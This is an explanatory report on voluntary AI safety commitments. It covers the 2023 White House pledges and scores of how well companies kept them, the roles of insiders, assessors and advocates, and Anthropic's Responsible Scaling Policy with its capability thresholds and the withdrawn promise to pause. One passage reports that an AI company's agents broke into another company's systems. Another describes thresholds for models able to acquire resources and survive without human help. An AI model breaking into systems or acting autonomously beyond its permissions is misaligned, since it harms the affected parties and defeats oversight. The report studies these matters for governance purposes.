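# Insiders and voluntary AI safety commitments: who sets the terms and how advocates respond

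## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and who helps write them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take a safety measure that no law requires. Most of the important promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 they have promised to test models before release, to protect model weights (the files that hold a trained model), to report what their systems can and cannot do, and lately to let outside examiners work inside their offices. In a recent example, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of safety practices, on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

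Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. They note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal and can work across countries with different legal systems. They also note that companies face no penalty for signing and then doing nothing, doing only part of what they promised, or acting where no outsider can see, and that the announcement alone can leave the public believing that something has changed. Critics of the current arrangement compare it to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

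### Four forms

The simplest voluntary commitment is a company's own policy. Most frontier developers now publish a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that sets out which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish such a framework, but the company still chooses most of what goes into it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, and that under these policies no institution can compel them to change or delay a release. The wording is also often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Most of the twelve companies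 attach conditional phrases to their critical commitments and leave the final decision to executives, and some weakened a commitment between versions without explaining why. The scores measure only the documents, though, and a company may do more than it publicly promises.

A joint pledge announced with a government adds political weight and several signatures. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to a list of safeguards that the White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The language was general, as it tends to be when rivals must all accept one text. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, pointed out that the text called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

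A code that helps a company show compliance with a law only partly fits the definition of a voluntary commitment. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts legal duties on suppliers of general-purpose models and lets them rely on a code of practice to show that they meet those duties. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then prove compliance some other way.

The last form is a contract with an outside assessor, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. Either party can hold the other to the terms, but the public, which is not a party, cannot. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls evaluators under contract "second-party" to distinguish them from researchers without one. The other party may also be a state body. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its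 voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

A single measure can take several of these forms and change from one to the next. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to take in embedded assessors, outside organisations whose staff work inside the developer for a period, and to give them employee-like access to its systems, documents and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The accord that both companies signed that month makes a weaker pledge, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed contracts with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the contracts but judged them well short of Altman's promise, because they cover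 short pilots, limit whom the assessors may talk to and give no access to internal Slack messages.

### What makes a commitment checkable

An outsider can tell whether a company kept its promise only if the promise includes a specific act, a date, a named checker, publication of the result, and a consequence for failure. Wang and colleagues ask for most of this. They want each commitment to state its goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it, and they suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after signing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint on who controls frontier AI. They want the name of the person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested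 this power should say so.

The seventh commitment in the 2023 White House text begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and also covers advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The text did not define what empowering a team required, so Wang and colleagues had to set their own standard to score it. They decided that a company met it by identifying its team publicly and documenting either adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The scoring for protecting children was more problematic. Meta earned the point for its partnership with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Although the researchers had broken all eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, their two scorers initially agreed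 on only 76% of the answers, and ambiguous wording was a core reason for the disagreements.

A checkable version of the promise about trust and safety teams might read as follows (the wording is an illustration, and no company has adopted it):

> By 31 March 2027 we will give the head of our trust and safety team written authority to block the release of any model. Assessor A, which has no other business with us, will examine every release decision we make in the following six months. By 31 October 2027 it will publish how many releases the team reviewed, how many the team opposed and how many of those went ahead anyway. If the report is late, or if any release went ahead over the team's objection, we will release no new model until our board has publicly explained the failure.

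A reader in November 2027 could check whether the company had done this. The consequence is the weak part, because a company can withdraw a penalty it imposes on itself. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues treat publication as a first step, a contract, which can give an outsider the power to order a stop, as a stronger one, and a law as stronger still. The numbers also need careful interpretation, because a team that blocks many releases may be vigilant or may be catching problems that the company should have dealt with much earlier.

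A commitment can be checkable without being demanding. A company could fill a whole framework with precise, dated, verifiable promises to do what it already planned to do. All sixteen companies in the White House study earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, a practice that, as Wang and colleagues observe, the market already rewards.

Vague pledges can also become more specific after companies sign them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, according to a White House announcement on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The report mentions no penalty for missing either date.

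### Who takes part, and in what role

People shape voluntary AI safety commitments in five ways. They can draft the text, negotiate its wording with another party that must also accept it, or endorse the finished version by lending their name to it. They can also assess whether the company did what it promised, or publicly criticise the text or the company's conduct as inadequate.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including senior executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their endorsement does not mean that the companies wrote the statement, and most of the employees who signed it will not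 have drafted it either.

Negotiation is the hardest role to see from outside. In September 2026, Amodei said that assessors should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

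Many of the people who help write voluntary AI safety commitments are insiders, meaning their knowledge or access comes from working for an AI developer or under an agreement with one. Former staff and contracted assessors count as insiders. Advocates campaign for AI safety rules from outside the companies, though some once worked there.

| Who | What they tend to know | What may hold them back |
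|---|---|---|
| Executives and policy staff | The company's plans, and what it would refuse to sign | Their shares, investors, rivals' pace |
| Serving researchers | How models behave in training, and which tests staff ran or skipped | Pay and shares, confidentiality rules, fear of dismissal |
| Former staff | Much the same, up to the day they left | Confidentiality duties that outlast the job, shares they still hold, the next employer |
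| Contracted assessors | Whatever the contract lets them see | Publication clauses, who pays, hope of being invited back |
| Advocates | Law, politics and the public record | Lack of inside access, their funders' priorities |
| Officials who have worked for or advised developers | How rules get made, and something of how the companies work | Old ties, reliance on companies for information, later jobs |

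An AI company executive who promises to pause puts very large contracts at risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while preparing to list its shares.

Some researchers at AI companies speak bluntly about the risks and stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods hold up, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent and said that his company does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. His colleague Jacob Coxon made his criticism while resigning. We can't tell from these two cases how many others keep quiet. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on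 accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC reported that two of them believed the company had punished them for how they communicated with outside assessors, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and the dismissals could have that effect whichever account is right.

Assessors have been fairly open about their limits. When it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said that it had changed no conclusion as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal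 oversight. The hope of future access is a subtler constraint. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stood by their findings.

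AVERI, an auditing institute, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule under which the audited company "can pay but not select". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the assessors' own association, would bar assessors from accepting payment that depends on their findings and from having any other significant business with the developer.

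Advocates usually have to rely on public information. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) used it to check whether OpenAI had kept commitments that state attorneys general secured from the company when it restructured. Outsiders can do this without anyone's permission, but they will miss any breach that never becomes public.

Some people have worked in more than one of these categories. Paul Christiano ran a safety team at OpenAI before the US Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute in 2024. Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, and has served as US science envoy for AI. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed AI grants at a philanthropy and now heads Guidelight. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) treats the funders and staff shared by Guidelight and other organisations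 as a threat to independence. A career like Hedley's also teaches people where a framework is weak.

### Two expectations about the law

People who accept voluntary terms often expect them to prepare the way for codification, in which a voluntary commitment becomes a legal duty. The Biden White House called the 2023 company commitments "an important bridge to government action" (White House 2023) and later said that the president's executive order on AI "built on" them (White House 2024). The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The reasoning is that a pledge gives lawmakers tested wording and gives companies practice, and that a company already doing the work has less reason to fight a law requiring it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a precedent in banking. At a time when the country still lacked a central bank, banks in New York agreed to let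 their clearing house inspect them and expel any that failed, a role later set out in statute.

The rival expectation is forestalling, in which a voluntary measure weakens pressure for a law. Scholars often call this preemption, a word also used separately for a federal law displacing state laws. Officials can point to the pledge as proof that someone is dealing with the problem, and companies can call a statute redundant. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" around the time they signed the 2026 accord, and NPR interpreted the document as a sign that there would be no government regulation for now. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

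The two expectations are harder to separate than they look, because a law can pass and still be weak. If a statute copies a commitment in the companies' own wording, including its escape clauses, the public may gain little. That would be a form of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. So it matters both whether a law passes and how its contents compare with what its supporters first proposed.

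When a voluntary measure replaces a binding one after companies have made safety commitments, the timing alone is weak evidence that the commitments caused the change. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government review of AI models before release, in place of the 90 days of mandatory testing proposed in an earlier draft, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. But the order followed weeks of conflict inside the White House over how far to regulate AI, and the White House might have dropped mandatory testing even if no company had made any commitments.

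## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises about AI safety at the White House. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government, and researchers have since had time to check some of them.

### How officials and companies reached the text

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. Ben Buchanan, who became the president's special adviser on AI the following month, told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the meeting dealt with the need for voluntary commitments. He said the administration then "worked with them on those commitments", and the companies came back in July with promises they were ready to make. By his account, the administration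 and the companies produced the text jointly, but he did not say who proposed or removed which clauses.

Buchanan has a stake in how the 2023 pledge is judged. He helped write it and has consulted for Anthropic and other firms (Sanger, 2026). In 2024 he was still in office and defending the policy. His chronology fits the official record, so there is little reason to doubt it, but his description of the promises as "meaningful" deserves more caution.

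Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the wider effort, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Reed now works for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and media. He will run its new Youth AI Safety Institute, whose funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Two of the officials closest to the text went on to do work that a signatory helped to fund, though this does not show that a company influenced either man in 2023.

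Less is known about the company side. Maginative's *Top AI Companies Meet at White House, Commit to Voluntary Governance Measures* lists the executives who came to the July meeting, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Kent Walker of Google, but their attendance doesn't show that they helped draft the commitments. In a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who later advised the government's AI Safety Institute, also recalled a negotiation with chief executives, in which he remembered the companies agreeing to let the government test their newest models before release. The July text commits companies to internal and external testing and mentions "independent domain experts", but it gives no public body a right of access. Reich may have conflated two events, since Buchanan said in June 2024 that the companies had by then promised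 the institute early access.

Civil society groups had some contact with the White House during these months. In the spring Reed hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. Biden met researchers in San Francisco in June, and in July the vice president met consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders. According to the White House fact sheet, the administration consulted twenty foreign governments "on the voluntary commitments" but met civil rights and labour leaders "to discuss risks related to AI". Those leaders may never have seen a draft. The companies, meanwhile, asked for a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity and got one. Buchanan did credit civil society with one idea in the text, the public reports on each model known as model cards.

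### The eight commitments and existing practice

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), runs to three pages. A sentence near the top limits any commitment that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text names GPT-4, Claude 2 and several others as examples of that frontier. Those commitments therefore covered none of the models already on sale. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the explicit focus on frontier models notable.

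Experts regarded the promises as already reflected in what the companies did, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprint of a New York Times report. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* was more careful and wrote that the companies "may already be following" most of them. Neither went through the list item by item. The wording of the commitments, and what companies could document later, allow a rough sorting:

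| Commitment | What the companies promised | Existing practice in July 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers, including help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias | Largely, though few companies could later show that they covered every listed danger |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for exchanging news of risks and of attempts to get round safeguards | Mostly new; four signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that month |
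| 3. Security of model weights | Restrict access, store weights securely, watch for insider threats | Largely; the weights were valuable trade secrets |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to existing bug bounty programmes | Partly; the text itself refers to existing programmes |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | Develop watermarks or similar labels for audio and images, with tools to detect them | Mostly new |
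| 6. Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations and safety tests for significant new models | Partly; companies already had commercial reasons to advertise capabilities |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Prioritise work on bias, privacy and similar harms | Largely; the text sets no minimum and asks for no measurable increase |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for uses such as cancer detection, and public education about AI | Largely; building useful systems was already their business |

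The *Times* reporters called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and used the third commitment as their example. The companies promised strict security without specifying what that meant, and would have wanted to protect their intellectual property anyway. Buchanan disagreed about the sixth, which he called "a big request". He has a point, since a promise to continue an existing practice can still matter if competition later gives a company a reason to stop. But someone has to check whether the company has stopped, and the text didn't assign anyone to do so.

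### Nine more signatories

On 12 September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions an executive order already in preparation. The eight commitments stayed essentially the same, but officials changed the scope to cover any generative model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. This mattered because several of the new companies were well behind the frontier and might never have built a model that the July wording covered.

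In *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, Seamans noted that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were missing from the July 2023 signatories. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, which brought the total to sixteen. xAI had still not signed.

The commitments used the same text for every company, which suited some companies poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that companies that largely don't develop models were asked to tighten security around model weights. They would prefer commitments written for a particular company or a particular role in the supply chain.

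### First reactions

Officials, companies and advocates all called the commitments a first step, but they differed on what should follow. Nick Clegg of Meta hoped that other governments would follow the model. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the promises on testing and transparency but also asked for "enforceable accountability measures", as Common Dreams (2023) reported. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made much the same argument. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, was "very happy to see this modest, but necessary, step". Reich, who had not yet joined the AI Safety Institute, called it "a big step forward". Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), thought the step valuable but wrote that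 it "must lead towards future binding regulations".

Most of these people saw no conflict between accepting the pledge and demanding a law. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, was more suspicious of the pledge. He said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" after promising to act responsibly, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. Paul Barrett of New York University objected that nobody could enforce the commitments and wanted Congress to legislate promptly.

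Critics also objected to how the text was produced. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House AI Safeguards*, a news digest from Improve the News, summarised the view that a closed-door meeting with executives was not enough and that the public should deliberate widely on the issues AI might raise. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the European Union was missing from the list of partners consulted. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the administration, was more positive about the process, in which he found "good stuff", than about the content, which he called "a bit of a mixed bag".

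The official record lends some support to the complaint about private talks, since it documents much closer work on the text with companies than with civil society. It is harder to say what open talks would have changed. Advocates could have pressed publicly for stronger terms, and the public would have seen any refusal, but every line needed the companies' consent and they could still have declined. Venkatasubramanian also made a hopeful case for a weak pledge, arguing that companies that adopt safeguards voluntarily show that safeguards needn't end innovation. A legislator could later use that against the same companies.

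### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check in 2025. They answered 30 yes-or-no questions about each company, with two to seven questions per commitment. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They used an AI search tool to help find documents, which they read themselves. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team settled the answer.

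The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. No company earned every point. OpenAI's five misses included a programme for detecting insider threats and reporting its model's limitations. Averages for the individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
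|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | Companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Vague wording; only Google earned all four points |
| Information sharing | 53% | Every company belonged to a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share information with the government |
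| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger the text lists |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper gives two figures for the commitment on model weights, which ranks last with either one. The figures differ only because the paper lists Palantir among the companies with no points in one place and gives it full marks in another.

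The top score is somewhat inflated because companies with no audio or image models automatically received four points out of 30, and a fifth if they belonged to the consortium. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Since every question counts equally towards the total, each automatic point counts as much as a point for evidence that a company guards its model weights against theft.

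The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The earlier group had slightly more time to publish evidence, but both had more than fifteen months, and the researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's ordinary business. If so, high scores partly reflect who wrote the terms, since companies that helped to shape the text in the spring of 2023 were unlikely to agree to much that they couldn't do.

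Scoring public documents also has limits that better scoring could not remove. A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence, but a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything, since only the sixth commitment required publication. The problem is worst for model weights, where a detailed account of the defences could help a thief, although at least one company publicly answered each question on the subject. A point also does not show that the pledge changed anything, because the company might have done the same without signing. And a company can earn a point despite conduct that contradicts it, as Meta did on child protection.

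Wang and colleagues did not take the companies' word that they had met their commitments. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by releasing material about its models to everyone. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave no credit for sharing, which they took to mean sharing something not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no credit for it. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies, without endorsing every claim on the page.

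### Asking the companies directly

Journalists and advocates also questioned the companies. A year after the original announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research but less on information sharing and reporting.

On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for written accounts of their progress by 16 January. It invited them to address each commitment separately and link to public evidence, and it later published the correspondence. The letters also covered a separate accord on AI and elections. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon on 28 January, after a reminder, with a general statement that did not address the commitments one by one.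 Schrantz described red-teaming, partnerships and invisible watermarks in some detail. On security, Schrantz explained how Amazon encrypts customers' data but not who can access the weights of Amazon's own models.

Google answered on 17 January, following the numbered list. It reported a $10 million fund for AI safety research, set up with other companies and philanthropies, and a new team for testing harmful content. Some of its other evidence was thin. Under information sharing, for example, Google cited signing another voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Under model weights, it described a security framework and a new industry coalition, but no programme for detecting insider threats, which the 2023 text requires. An advocate who receives such a letter learns what the company wants to highlight but cannot make it fill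 the gaps.

### The executive order and its revocation

The administration turned part of the pledge into a legal duty. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies give the Commerce Department detailed results of their safety tests before release. Buchanan described the act to the Washington AI Network as a wartime authority. The order did not limit what companies could develop. It also led to the AI Safety Institute, a unit within the department that was to write testing standards. Officials planned to base the questions companies had to answer on those standards.

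The order was stronger than the pledge but narrower. The government could now demand test results that companies had previously shared only by choice. Those results went to officials, however, and what the public learned still depended on the companies. When the interviewer asked about training data, Buchanan replied that the government had no legal power to make companies disclose it publicly and that Congress would have to address the question. He also said the companies supported the institute and lent it technical expertise while it prepared the guidance that would shape what they were asked.

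President Trump revoked the order in 2025. He did not cancel the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the binding measure built on them. The institute survived under a new name, though Sanger calls it "a bit player" in current debates.

Buchanan told Sanger in 2026 that the administration had recognised from the start that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". Documents from the time support his recollection. The July 2023 text describes itself as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Biden said on the day that AI would need "some new laws, regulations and oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*, and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said that "we do need legislation".

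The companies may have had other aims, one of which, according to a July 2023 *Times* report, was "to forestall, or shape" regulation. The report also predicted that the agreement was unlikely to slow efforts to pass laws. That prediction held for the executive branch, which issued an order about three months later. The effect on Congress is harder to judge. Its members were "far from agreement on rules" before the pledge could have had any effect, so their failure to write the testing duty into a statute is poor evidence that the companies forestalled one. That failure did leave the duty dependent on an executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress.

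## Company safety frameworks and the dropped promise to pause

The White House commitments asked companies to look for dangerous capabilities in their models but set no point at which a company had to stop. Two months later Anthropic, one of the signatories, promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It made the promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026.

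### How an if-then framework works

Anthropic promised in the policy that if a model turned out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company would put certain safeguards in place before going further. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a limited ability to act on their own. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

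The threshold for acting alone shows how the parts fit together:

1. Anthropic set a threshold. A model would reach level 3 if it had an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks that test the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive in the world without human help.
2. Anthropic would test for this during training, every time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It would also test every three months, in case new tools or fine-tuning had made an existing model more capable.
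3. A model that reached the threshold would need level 3 safeguards. Before training it further, Anthropic had to secure the weights so well that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing it, Anthropic had to let leading experts try to get help with a catastrophic attack out of it, and they had to fail.
4. If the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious and built a better one. Otherwise the pause would last until the measures were in place.

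Anthropic designed the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the warning threshold is 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but the next test, at 396 units, would trigger it before the model reached 600.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to have a named officer report any shortcomings to the board every quarter. This made the policy much more specific than the White House text. However, Anthropic's own staff would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The policy also allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent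 global catastrophe.

### Who devised the idea

Anthropic credited the idea behind its policy to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an evaluation group that began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center and is now METR, a standalone nonprofit. A week after the policy took effect, ARC Evals explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The group attributed much of the intellectual content to Christiano and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

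Several of these people changed employers as the idea spread. Christiano, for example, joined the AI Safety Institute. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full-time in January 2025. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, had come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and had also worked at OpenAI. Their expertise made the policy possible, but it also meant that Anthropic's policy and the first published standard for judging such policies came from overlapping groups of people.

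METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, a company would continue until dangerous capabilities appeared and then stop. METR also wanted companies to gain practice that regulators could later draw on. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. It reworded this point in October 2023 after readers worried that it was suggesting the opposite. Christiano made the same point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*.

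METR's draft also allowed a company to continue development despite unacceptable risks if others were racing ahead and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

### The dispute of 2023

Some safety advocates at the time were campaigning for an immediate pause in AI development. Hubinger (2023) welcomed their campaign in *RSPs are pauses done right* but thought it lacked a concrete policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. His political argument was that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict limits on models that did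 not yet exist.

Hubinger's plan depended on governments using the policies as a basis for binding rules after companies had adopted them. Once 80% of companies had committed to a standard, he argued, governments would have an obvious way to deal with the reckless ones that hadn't. Later, regulators would require developers of the most dangerous models to show that they understood how those models worked, and would block further scaling until they could. He presented this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

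Simeon Campos (2023), who worked on AI standards and had spent months studying safety rules in other dangerous industries, replied as simeon_c in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared the policies with ISO 31000, a general international risk management standard. An organisation that follows such a standard first decides how much risk it will accept, then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each outcome, and reduces the risks until they are acceptable. Campos objected that scaling policies began with a few alarming capabilities and never stated an acceptable level of risk. For example, Anthropic had written that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the real world by itself. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if a model did survive,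 nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

He also objected to METR's exception, which he called the "white knight clause", because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that its rivals are worse, and every company thinks its rivals are. He acknowledged that Anthropic's version was weaker, but he thought a clause like METR's destroyed the commitment.

Campos and a commenter on Hubinger's post both feared that policymakers would mistake the policies for adequate protection. Campos proposed calling them "voluntary safety commitments" and having each one refer to a separate document setting out the regulation that would be sufficient.

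Hubinger replied that he also considered the existing policies insufficient, but he expected weak rules to make stronger ones easier to pass, because new chances to legislate would keep arising as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there was too little time to keep revising the rules before the risks became serious.

### From one company to the Seoul summit

The British government had taken an interest in such policies by autumn 2023. In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic encouraged that interest, called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy, and urged all frontier developers to adopt something similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

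In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the Seoul summit, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text names no authors, and its main elements closely resemble METR's. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Companies still chose their own thresholds for when severe risks would become intolerable, but the framework had to state them and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If it could not do so, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

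Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had published a framework, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. If their count is complete, at least four of the sixteen Seoul signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline, and more if some of the twelve companies had not signed in Seoul. The 2025 study that scored frameworks on 65 criteria also covered twelve companies, so the total seems to have grown little since then.

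### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The previous version, 2.2 (2025), still included the promise to pause, although the company had already widened the exception in version 2.0.

| Version | What it promised about pausing | When Anthropic might go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
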